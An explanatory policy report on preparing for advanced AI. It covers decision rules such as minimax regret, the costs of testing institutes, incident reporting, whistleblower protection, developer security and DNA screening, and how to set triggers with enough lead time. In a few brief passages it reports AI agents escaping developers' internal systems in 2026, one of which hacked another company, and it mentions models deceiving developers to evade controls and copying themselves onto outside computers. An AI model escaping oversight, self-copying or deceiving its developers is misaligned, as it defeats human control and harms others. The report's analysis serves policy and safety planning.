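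Mengesha and colleagues also suggest that if most decision rules keep producing the same ranking, a government could act before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. That would be very useful, but the rules that agreed in the pilot did so partly because they share a requirement. They all require an effectiveness of at least 2, so a measure that passes one has already met part of the standard for the others. The only rule with a stricter requirement produced a different winner.

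### Minimax regret

A measure with a high no-regret score helps in many scenarios, but other measures might have helped more. Decision theorists use "regret" to mean how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice in the same scenario. Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, planners find each option's largest possible regret and choose the option for which it is smallest.

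The following table uses invented values, where a higher number is a better outcome. The regrets are in brackets.

| Option | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 90 (0) | 50 (10) | 10 (70) | 70 |
| Prepared package | 70 (20) | 60 (0) | 60 (20) | 20 |
| Waiting | 0 (90) | 40 (20) | 80 (0) | 90 |

If AI arrives late, waiting gives the best result, 80, while the crash programme gives 10, a regret of 70. The prepared package wins because its worst regret is only 20. But it has that regret in two of the three futures and is the best choice only in the middle one. A no-regret option would have to be the best in every column, and few real policies are, so "low-regret" is usually the more accurate name.

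*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) sets out the rule's practical attractions. Planners do not need probabilities, and a public body can show that it followed a fixed procedure and favoured no one. The rule is also more sensible than just avoiding the worst outcome. If one scenario is a disaster whatever anybody does, a planner who looks only at the worst outcome will base the decision on tiny differences in how bad that disaster is.

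However, the result depends heavily on which scenarios the planners include. Without late arrival, the crash programme's worst regret falls to 10 while the package's stays at 20, so the crash programme wins. Dropping the middle scenario changes nothing. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) proves a general version of this for choices along a single scale, such as how much electricity capacity Great Britain should buy. Under conditions that usually hold in practice, two extreme scenarios determine the answer, and the others matter only if one of them becomes more extreme. Planners who adopt the rule to avoid arguing about probabilities may have to argue about the two extremes instead.

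The result can also depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose someone adds a worldwide moratorium to the table, worth 150 if AI arrives early and 0 otherwise. Its worst regret is 80, so it is not chosen. But it raises the best possible result for early arrival to 150, which also raises the package's worst regret to 80. The crash programme's worst regret is still 70, so it now wins. Anderson and Zachary warn that this lets interested parties manipulate the process. For example, a supporter of the crash programme could propose the moratorium only to change the winner.

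### Worst regret applied to safety research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses minimax regret to decide how an AI company should divide its computing power. In Gan's model, the company normally gives 50% to making its AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. This split has a 75% probability of leading to a catastrophe, on assumptions that Gan takes from others' judgements. A regulator can demand more safety research, but only within limits on how much service customers lose and how much progress slows.

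The regulator has to commit without knowing how well safety research works. Gan considered 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is unproductive or becomes less useful as models grow stronger. In others, it also speeds up the development of more capable AI. Gan compared 11,804 fixed ways of dividing the computing power in all 13 cases. Under the main limit on lost services, the division with the smallest worst-case regret raised safety research's share to 14.5% by reducing the customers' share.

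The worst regret was 5.9 percentage points, meaning that in the least favourable case the chance of catastrophe was 5.9 points higher than it would have been under a regulator who knew the truth. In the ten cases where safety research does not speed up capabilities, the regret was zero to two decimal places. Knowing in advance whether this speed-up exists would eliminate the worst regret, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. This suggests that whether safety research speeds up capabilities is the question most worth investigating before the decision. These figures assume that customers can immediately use the computing power that capability research eventually frees. If they cannot, the best rule also cuts capability research.

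A policy can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. Gan's chosen rule leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe in the baseline case. If the danger continues after AI reaches its final level in the model, the chance is over 99%, yet the regret is zero because no permitted option does better. A minister who heard only that a policy had almost no regret could badly underestimate the risk.

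### Biased scenario sets

In the mid-2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security drew up a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Homeland Security* (2005), 12 of the 15 were terrorist attacks. If the department had counted scenarios as Mengesha and colleagues do, a measure useful only against terrorism could have scored 12, while one useful only in a flu pandemic could have scored 1.

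Despite the bias, GAO judged that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the final list, such as search and rescue, were useful in disasters of all kinds. But every capability for preventing emergencies concerned terrorism, and most of the grant money was for terrorism preparedness. This emphasis came partly from the scenarios and partly from legislation and presidential directives that had called for it. State and local officials told GAO that the funding focused too much on terrorism.

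Most of the scenarios used by Mengesha and colleagues imply rapid progress. They compared the scenarios with five possible worlds of 2030 that the British government had described, and every scenario fitted at least two. They conclude that the resulting measures are no-regret under the government's own view of the future. This is too strong, since a scenario that fits two worlds may be impossible in the other three. Only 14% of the scenarios fitted "Slow Burn", the world least like one of rapid progress.

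A more basic gap is that every scenario in the library is a crisis, so the ratings cannot show whether a measure is worth having if no crisis comes. Sceptics expect that future, and it is the one in which planners would most regret an unnecessary measure. Planners should include at least one scenario in which AI progress stalls and one in which it continues without serious harm.

### Policies that people already favoured

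One use of "no regret" in AI policy comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter *Import AI*. Clark's statement also appears in a forum debate, where a commenter quoted it to give the context of another passage that critics had attacked. In issue 405, *What if the timelines are correct?* (Clark, 2025), Clark listed four things to do regardless of when powerful AI arrives:

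- build up independent testing of AI systems
- help governments to monitor AI's effects on the economy
- invest in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- make leading AI developers more secure

Clark introduced these as policies he had already been advocating. They may still be good policies, and independent testing appears on nearly everyone's list, but nobody had rated them against a set of scenarios. The third would probably not be useful in every scenario, because more chips and electricity could help developers reach a dangerous capability sooner, leaving less time for every other preparation. AI companies, including Clark's own, also need large quantities of both.

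Sarma and colleagues take a similar position on American AI research, computing infrastructure and talent. They would support these continuously whatever the forecasts, partly because stopping and starting would risk losing ground to competitors. Someone who thinks racing is the main danger would reject that reason, and with it the claim that the policy is safe in every future. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* is more cautious and treats the choice of no-regret investments as a question for research. Anyone who calls a measure no-regret should at least be able to name the scenario in which it does worst.

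### Bets that matter most if AI arrives soon

Clark says the four policies would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and describes three "regretful actions" that might be necessary in that case but would be serious mistakes in others. Developers could adopt security so strict that working for them became unpleasant. Governments could make independent testing compulsory before release. People worried about AI could publicise or demonstrate particular misuses, but they might lose credibility if nothing happened, or give someone the idea if something did. The critics on the forum had quoted Clark's worries about the downsides of strict security and compulsory testing as evidence that Anthropic was resisting regulation. In context, Clark seems to be asking whether short timelines would justify such actions despite their downsides.

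A search for measures that help in every future will leave out all three regretful actions. It also leaves out the crash programme in the invented table, which scores 20 points better than the package if AI arrives early. Whether that gain justifies the risk depends on how likely each arrival date is, which minimax regret ignores. If the only alternative to early arrival is middle arrival, the crash programme has the better average result once the chance of early arrival exceeds one in three. If the only alternative is late arrival, that chance has to exceed 71%.

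Mengesha and colleagues offer a partial remedy by applying a second rule to the same ratings. Their "insurance" rule counts the scenarios of global catastrophe or worse in which a measure is effective and has no substitute. They found four measures that were needed only in the very worst scenarios, all for containment: the power to cut off computing, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government can keep such measures on a separate list and decide how much insurance it wants.

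Some work aimed at early arrival also keeps part of its value if AI arrives late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of urgent safety research, which builds a community of researchers who can move on to other problems. It adds that some work for later arrival has to start now, so a government cannot put all its effort into preparing for early arrival and leave the rest until afterwards.

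Some actions that a government might regret have much smaller downsides as shelf-ready policies. Compulsory testing, for example, slows developers down only once it is in force. Strict security is harder to hold in reserve, because a company cannot vet its staff and rebuild its computer systems in the week after a warning. A government has to decide whether to pay for measures like this before it knows whether AI will arrive early.

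## What the cheap measures cost and deliver

People who call a measure no-regret usually assume it is also cheap. Winter and Bullock go further, saying their programme would place only negligible burdens on AI companies, with taxpayers paying for nearly all of it. Enough budgets and laws now exist to check that claim for five popular measures: government testing institutes, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, security at AI developers, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It is about right for whistleblower protection but much too optimistic for security.

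### Government testing institutes

A testing institute employs technical staff to find out what new models can do and how easily users can get round their safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November. It took months to create and longer to staff. DSIT, the department then responsible for the institute, reported in July 2026 that it had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models (*Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26*, 2026).

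The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million per financial year. The New York Times mentions £360 million of government backing, which must be a total for several years. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If spread over three years, for example, that would raise the annual budget above £100 million.

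The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. The Trump administration renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives $11 million, and IFP, a think tank, gives $15 million. Britain spends £66 million (about $88 million), roughly six to nine times as much. Staff numbers are harder to compare because NIST describes the centre's teams only as small, and the 93 posts in the budget submission cover NIST's entire AI programme.

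IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year for the work that the White House's AI Action Plan gives it, which is roughly what Britain already spends. The administration's request for 2027 would add $16 million and 34 posts, bringing the total to $27 million, less than a third of IFP's estimate. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it counts from a figure before inflation. NIST aims to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. That is $4 million per extra report, although the money would also pay for tests that NIST doesn't publish. The administration assumes in its request that hiring delays will leave a quarter of the new capacity unused in the first year.

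The British institute has achieved a lot for its budget. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the developers, who try to fix them. In one case, its staff took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States given access, and it released findings six days after the announcement. But it has no regulatory power, developers do not tell it how they train their models, and it keeps much of its research private.

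CAISSI's recent record is worse, and having less money is only part of the reason. It has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report there informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there outright.

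Some expect the move to bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Britain's institute has also moved closer to the head of government and now belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Being closer to power could help an institute get its warnings acted on, which the British one cannot do by itself, but outsiders still cannot check results they never see.

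A statute would make the American centre harder to abolish. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. But neither a statute nor a larger budget guarantees stable leadership, and a testing centre that loses its director every few months is unlikely to be ready when needed.

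Testing will probably also become more expensive. In July 2026 the British institute warned that tests run on a small computing budget can understate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Pay is a problem too. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up packages worth millions at AI companies. NIST budgets between about $144,000 and $169,000 for most of its new specialists. Both institutes therefore depend on skilled people being willing to earn far less than they could elsewhere, and that willingness may not last if the work stops mattering.

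Testing would still be useful if AI progress reached a plateau, because some models can already break into computer networks and officials need to know which ones can. Winter and Bullock are too pessimistic about testing when they concede that their measures would be mostly redundant in that case. Money spent on testing is more likely to be wasted because nobody acts on the results than because progress stalls.

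### Incident reporting

Incident reporting laws require developers to tell an authority when something goes badly wrong with a model. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, created a channel for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act impose similar duties. The EU's reporting deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act.

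| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
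| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| What can follow | The office can pass the information on, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | The Commission can demand information, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider |

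The European authority can act on the model itself, but California's emergency office cannot order a developer to change or withdraw anything. California's penalties apply to breaches of the law, such as a failure to report, and not to the incident itself. A Californian report is therefore useful mainly as a signpost, and only if someone with powers the office lacks reads it.

SB 53 has a large gap as a signpost, because it counts loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) as a critical safety incident only if death or injury results. In July 2026, an agent broke out of a developer's internal systems and hacked another company without hurting anyone. A developer may have to report such an incident only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, and did so in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A government that wants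 early warning needs to hear about near misses, as aviation regulators do. The European code comes closer, since it treats the theft or self-copying of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

There is little evidence yet on how many incidents developers report. California's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, and New York's law takes effect only then. Reports to the European AI Office are confidential. Published counts will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that models are safe, that the definition of an incident is narrow, or that companies are not reporting incidents.

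Winter and Bullock illustrate the cost to companies with a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed but never finalized. The rule would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. That description leaves out the work behind the email, such as running safety tests, documenting security and paying lawyers to decide what the rule covers, but the largest developers already do most of this. SB 53 largely requires them to publish documents like those they used to publish voluntarily. Complying with the European code takes more work, including a detailed report on each model, so its cost rises with the number of releases.

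Reporting also requires the government to have secure storage for sensitive reports and people who understand them. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments generally have either. They would leave detailed reporting to the federal government and let the states require companies to publish less sensitive information.

A measure that is cheap to comply with, like the Biden rule, can still be hard to keep in place if it lacks its own statute. Developers accepted the rule's basic idea during the consultation, and OpenAI and Anthropic asked only for changes to the details and for secure handling. But the administration had based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, and some conservatives objected to that. Officials dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

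If AI progress stalls, incident reporting wastes very little because there will be few incidents to report. It is most likely to fail when a dangerous model comes from a developer outside the law's reach.

### Whistleblower protection

Developers decide what to include in their reports. Whistleblower protection bars them from sacking or punishing employees who tell the authorities what was left out.

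Most employees of frontier AI companies already have some protection because California law covers anyone who reports a breach of the law. But it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Winter and Bullock use Mythos as an example. A company that released a similar model without warning would probably have acted legally, even if criminals had then used the model to attack thousands of unpatched systems. An employee who warned officials beforehand would have had no breach to report.

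SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" critical safety risks. An engineer who discovers a problem while working on something else may not qualify. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it generally does not cover dangers that break no law.

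The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect disclosures to US agencies about "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security. The Federal Railroad Safety Act is a precedent, since it protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions even if no one has broken a rule.

For companies, the main cost is an occasional lawsuit from a disgruntled former employee. They also worry that employees will leak trade secrets. That concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but weaker for disclosures to an agency that can keep them confidential. The government has to pay someone to receive and judge the reports. Judging a warning about a model's behaviour requires an expert, and CAISI's troubles suggest that the United States can't assume it will have one.

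We don't know how many warnings employees now suppress, so the benefit of whistleblower protection is hard to measure. There may be none for years and then a single very large one. Protection achieves nothing if nobody inside the company recognises the danger, or if the danger comes from a company abroad, but it costs so little that these limits hardly matter.

### Security at AI developers

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring. Since the summer of 2026, developers have also had to worry about a model getting out by itself. Security therefore appears on most no-regret lists, including the one from Clark of Anthropic.

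RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to attack a developer and proposed five levels of protection. The lowest would stop amateurs, and the highest would stop most operations by the most capable states. RAND concluded that reaching the highest level would require much more investment over the following years. Companies have started with lower levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise certain access. It did not claim that these would stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

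Developers seldom publish what they spend on security. Security can also slow research, because researchers get less done when they need a colleague's approval to access a model or cannot connect their computers to the internet. Asking for these measures costs a government little, but adopting them may be very expensive for the firm.

Companies will pay for some security themselves because their models are very valuable. But if a theft would cost a company $1 billion in lost business and the public $20 billion in damage, the company has a commercial reason to spend up to $1 billion to prevent it, but no more. Security that protects only against ordinary criminals may therefore be rational for a developer and still too weak for everyone else. A government can close the gap with a legal standard, or share the cost by lending expertise from its intelligence agencies.

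Basic security is useful in nearly every future, because it protects trade secrets and customers' data even if AI progress stalls. The most demanding security is useful mainly if somebody builds a model that a foreign state badly wants to steal and that others cannot soon match. Even so, the case for starting early is stronger for this security than for the other four measures, because a company cannot rebuild its systems at short notice.

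### Screening of synthetic DNA orders

A model might tell a novice how to make a virus, but the novice would still need the virus's genetic material. Companies make DNA to order and send it by post. When a company screens orders, software compares each one with the genes of known pathogens and toxins, and staff investigate suspicious matches and check who the customer is.

Large suppliers have screened voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity. The US government issued guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. A supplier can set up screening quickly, but the effort to get every supplier to do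 it has gone on for decades.

SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, both offer free screening software. Suppliers' main costs are expert staff to examine flagged orders, many of which turn out to be harmless, and the loss of customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. As DNA becomes cheaper, a fixed cost for each check becomes a larger share of the price. Voluntary screening therefore puts careful companies at a disadvantage, and many of them would be better off if the law required their competitors to screen too.

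Tests have found gaps in screening. In one that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A year later, scientists at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After the scientists worked with the software's makers on a fix, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to function.

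The MIT result is more worrying because an attacker needs only one careless supplier and the weakness had nothing to do with advanced AI. But the researchers were experts who set out to evade the checks. Screening may stop many of the novices who most worry AI policymakers, even if it does not stop experts. The repair also shows that defenders can keep up with some new AI methods if suppliers install the updates.

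Screening DNA orders depends less on forecasts about AI than the other four measures do. Terrorists could order DNA before language models existed, so screening is worth having even if AI progress stops. It would lose value if benchtop DNA printers without their own checks became common. Measures that act later cost much more. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £165 million for detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures. A country needs these in any case, but they mostly help after a pathogen has begun to spread.

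### The industry's objections

The most common objection, made by Thierer and the R Street Institute, is that compliance costs add up and fall hardest on small companies. Existing laws mostly address this with thresholds. SB 53 applies its incident-reporting duty only to developers that use enormous amounts of computing power, and its heavier requirements only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Few start-ups come near either threshold.

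Thresholds that spare small developers also let some capable models escape the rules. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology recommends updates every year, but the legislature still has to pass them.

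Companies also object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Confidential reports to an agency address most of this concern, but independent researchers can't see them. The objection that different state laws create a costly patchwork is stronger, and Winter and Bullock accept that states should harmonise their rules. California and New York have partly done so, though their reporting deadlines still differ, with one allowing 72 hours and the other 15 days.

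Government testing attracts the least opposition. Companies can easily favour tests that taxpayers fund and that cannot block a release.

These measures all cost far less than the strict rules they are supposed to postpone, except perhaps top-level security. They differ more in how much they achieve if no official ever has to make a decision.

| Measure | Cost and who pays | Time to set up | Does it work without a trigger? |
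|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | £66 million a year in Britain and $10–15 million in the US, from taxpayers; rising with the cost of good tests | Months to found, over two years to reach 100 technical staff | Partly: developers fix some flaws, but nothing obliges anyone to act on a dangerous result |
| Incident reporting | Modest staff and legal costs for firms; secure storage and expert readers for government | Three months from signature to start in California, about a year in New York | Barely: it supplies information for a decision |
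| Whistleblower protection | Occasional lawsuits for firms; expert readers for government | As long as a bill takes to pass | Barely: someone has to act on the warning |
| Developer security | Potentially very high for firms, including slower research | Years for protection against the most capable states | Yes |
| DNA screening | Free software, but staff time and lost orders for suppliers | Quick for one supplier; more than 15 years of mostly voluntary practice in the US | Yes, on every order that a supplier screens |

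## Setting a trigger that leaves enough time to act

An official who acts on a test result, an incident report or a whistleblower's warning may still be too late.

### The timing rule

A prepared measure works only if three delays together fit within the warning time:

detection delay + decision delay + lead time ≤ warning time

The detection delay is the time from the first usable sign of danger until the responsible officials know about it. The decision delay is how long they then take to decide, and the lead time starts when they decide.

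Suppose, using invented numbers, that the warning time will be 2, 6, 12 or 24 months, each equally likely. An unprepared government needs 2 months to detect the danger, 9 to decide what to do and 3 to do it. That makes 14 months, so it acts in time only if it gets the 24-month warning, a 25% chance. A prepared government also needs 2 months to detect the danger, but only 1 to decide and 2 to act. That makes 5 months, so it acts in time with any warning except the 2-month one, a 75% chance.

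| Government | Detection | Decision | Lead time | Total months | Chance of being on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 2 | 9 | 3 | 14 | 25% |
| Unprepared, but detects the danger at once | 0 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 50% |
| Unprepared, but its measure works at once | 2 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 50% |
| Unprepared, but decides in a month | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 75% |
| Measures ready, decision not | 2 | 9 | 2 | 13 | 25% |
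| Prepared | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 75% |

The decision delay is the one to cut first. Cutting it to a month achieves as much as full preparation, but with a month less slack, while perfect detection or a measure that takes effect instantly achieves less. A government that drafts its rules and hires its staff but leaves the decision for later needs 13 months, and is no more likely to be on time than one that has done nothing.

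The government's chance of acting on time affects the choice between preparing and regulating strictly. In the earlier invented example with a 20% chance of danger, the strict rule has an expected cost of 14. Preparation has an expected cost of 10.5 if the government has a 75% chance of acting on time, and 17.5 if it has a 25% chance. Preparation is better only if that chance is above 50%.

The prepared government still acts too late with only two months' warning, and removing any one of its three delays would not fix that. It could instead put the measure into force beforehand or look for an earlier sign. A sign that appeared three months sooner would lengthen the warnings to 5, 9, 15 and 27 months, and the prepared government would act in time in every case. But earlier signs are usually less reliable, so it would also act on more false alarms.

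Faster AI progress would shorten the warnings without shortening the delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining twentieth-century history at ten times its speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, but the people handling it would not have thought any faster. If every warning in the invented example were half as long, the unprepared government would always be late, and the prepared one would be on time half the time.

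### Adaptive pathways

Flood engineers often have to schedule decisions without knowing how quickly a danger will grow. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for doing this. Planners first define success, for example as no floods and a water shortage no more than once in ten years. They then work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer meet that definition, known as its adaptation tipping point. The date when those conditions arrive is the measure's "sell-by date". It differs between scenarios, and a rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years away on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

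Next, planners arrange the measures into pathways, where each measure takes over when the previous one reaches its sell-by date. They draw the pathways like a metro map, with transfer stations where they can switch measures. On one illustrative map, the current policy fails after four years. Measure B would then last only about five years. A and D would each last a century in any scenario, and C would too in all but one. A planner can reasonably start with C, but only if somebody watches for that scenario and it remains possible to switch to another measure.

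The resulting plan lists actions to take now, steps to take now to keep later options open, and signposts to monitor. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on a simplified version of Dutch water policy, relying partly on expert judgement. They call this a first tentative test, and the Thames provides a longer one.

### How the Thames plan sets its dates

In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, and its partners published a plan to protect London and the Thames Estuary until 2100. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes the plan as the first British strategy for tidal flooding to make recommendations for a range of possible climates. The best-known defence in the plan is the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close against high tides.

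Slides from the Environment Agency (2021) list ten indicators. Some are physical, such as sea level, river flows, erosion and the condition of the defences. Others include how often the barrier operates, how much property is at risk and what the public thinks about flooding. Some indicators have thresholds. For example, engineers have to raise the defences upstream of the barrier before it closes more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would interfere with maintenance and make the barrier less reliable.

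Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports what changed at the first full review.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what will replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

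According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the sea was rising about as fast as the planners had expected, so they had no reason to change the 2070 date. But the barrier was closing more often, which suggested that the upstream defences would need raising sooner. If the planners had compared only the sea level with their forecast, they would have kept the 2065 deadline for raising those defences.

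The deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement changed for a different reason. Planners find it by working backwards:

latest decision date = date the defence is needed − time to plan, approve and build it

The 2012 plan left 20 years between the decision and 2070. The Environment Agency now leaves 30, to allow time for planning and approval before construction starts. It also found that planning the downstream defences would take 10 to 15 years, not 5. Even if construction took no time, planning for the 2040 deadline would have to begin between 2025 and 2030.

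A lead time of 30 years may still be too short. In the press article *Before the flood*, the flood scientist Hannah Cloke notes that the existing barrier took 31 years to build after the 1953 flood that prompted it. At that pace, a decision in 2040 would produce a working barrier in 2071. Another expert in the article is fairly confident that the current barrier can last until 2050 or 2060, provided its operators make several changes. If it lasted only until 2060, a 30-year lead time would require a decision in 2030. The plan has some protection against errors in these estimates, because the Environment Agency will reassess all the options by 2030, and its *Taking an adaptive approach* allows the dates to move again after later reviews.

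Governments can work backwards in the same way for AI. Suppose that protecting models against the most capable foreign states takes three years and a government wants the protection by the end of 2027. It needed to decide by the end of 2024, so it is too late for a trigger to help. Triggers are useful only for measures that take less time to put in place than the warning allows.

AI also changes much faster than the sea level, and there is no gauge for it. The Thames planners took about a decade to complete their first full review, whereas AI forecasters recently revised their forecasts substantially after three months. Sarma and colleagues argue that even annual assessments will be too slow if powerful capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in near real time, including how long AI agents can work without help and how much AI research AI systems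 do themselves.

### If-then commitments

The usual trigger in AI policy is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky set out in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Mengesha and colleagues explain that an evaluation serves as a tripwire under such a commitment, so nobody has to predict when a model will be able to help make a weapon. Testers have to look for the ability, and everyone has to know who will do what if they find it.

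Leading developers have built their safety policies around this idea. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes those policies as of early 2026. Anthropic had AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models, OpenAI had "High" and "Critical" risk thresholds, and Google DeepMind had Critical Capability Levels. The companies promised not to release a model without the required safeguards, and they named the bodies that would decide.

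These triggers mostly dealt with one kind of hazard at a time. They did not cover, for example, a cyber attack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model that copies itself onto outside computers but fails to improve itself. Anthropic's approach also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without them. A public authority can't rely on a commitment that depends on the least careful company in the industry, even if a company can reasonably say that its own restraint achieves little once a rival has released something just as dangerous.

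Mengesha and colleagues therefore want states to be able to check and enforce developers' if-then commitments, and to make their own. A government's commitment needs to describe the response in as much detail as the trigger, stating who will act, under what legal authority, and with what staff and money.

### Capability, deployment or harm

A trigger can go off when tests show a capability, when a company deploys the model, or when somebody suffers harm. Suppose testers find a dangerous ability in January, the developer releases the model in May, and criminals use it to cause serious harm the following January. A prepared government that needs five months to act would finish seven months before the harm if it started at the test, three months before if it started at the release, and five months after if it waited for the harm.

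Sarma and colleagues recommend starting security measures once a capability has been demonstrated, which requires officials to have access to models before release. Release is easier to observe, but it comes too late for anything that goes wrong inside the company beforehand. A trigger tied to release would have missed the agents that escaped from developers' internal systems in 2026.

Capability triggers have the opposite problem, because a model can pass a dangerous test without making the world much more dangerous. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps defenders as well as attackers. Sarma and colleagues accept that practical barriers to misuse also matter. A sensible response is to start preparations when a model passes the test, but require further evidence before imposing the most expensive restrictions.

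Observed harm is the hardest evidence to dispute, but if that harm is a catastrophe, it gives no warning. Even so, test results alone may not persuade governments to accept burdensome restrictions. According to *The coordination gap*, many researchers expect such measures to become politically possible only after a harmful incident or a near miss. Near misses make good back-up triggers because they are more persuasive than a laboratory score and can happen early enough to leave some time to act.

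### Disputed thresholds and missed abilities

A trigger also fails if the people who must act cannot agree that it has been met. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. They compare this to climate negotiations, where disagreements about thresholds have blocked joint action.

Experiments suggest that good intentions do not solve the problem. In games based on climate policy, players had to invest together to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. *The coordination gap* reports that cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was or what crossing it would do. This happened even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate, because each invested less when they doubted that the others would invest. Real companies and governments can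 talk to each other and sign contracts, which should help, but they also have more to gain from delay.

*The coordination gap* proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and public agencies would file their if-then plans with a public authority. Each plan would list the thresholds, the actions and the money set aside for them. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. This could make promises more credible, but companies have commercial reasons to resist, because they couldn't reinterpret a trigger once it was published. A bond would also be useless unless somebody could rule that the trigger had been met.

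The government and the developer should agree on the test, the pass mark, who will judge the result and the deadline for judging it before the result is known. They should also agree on what happens if the result is unclear, since it often will be.

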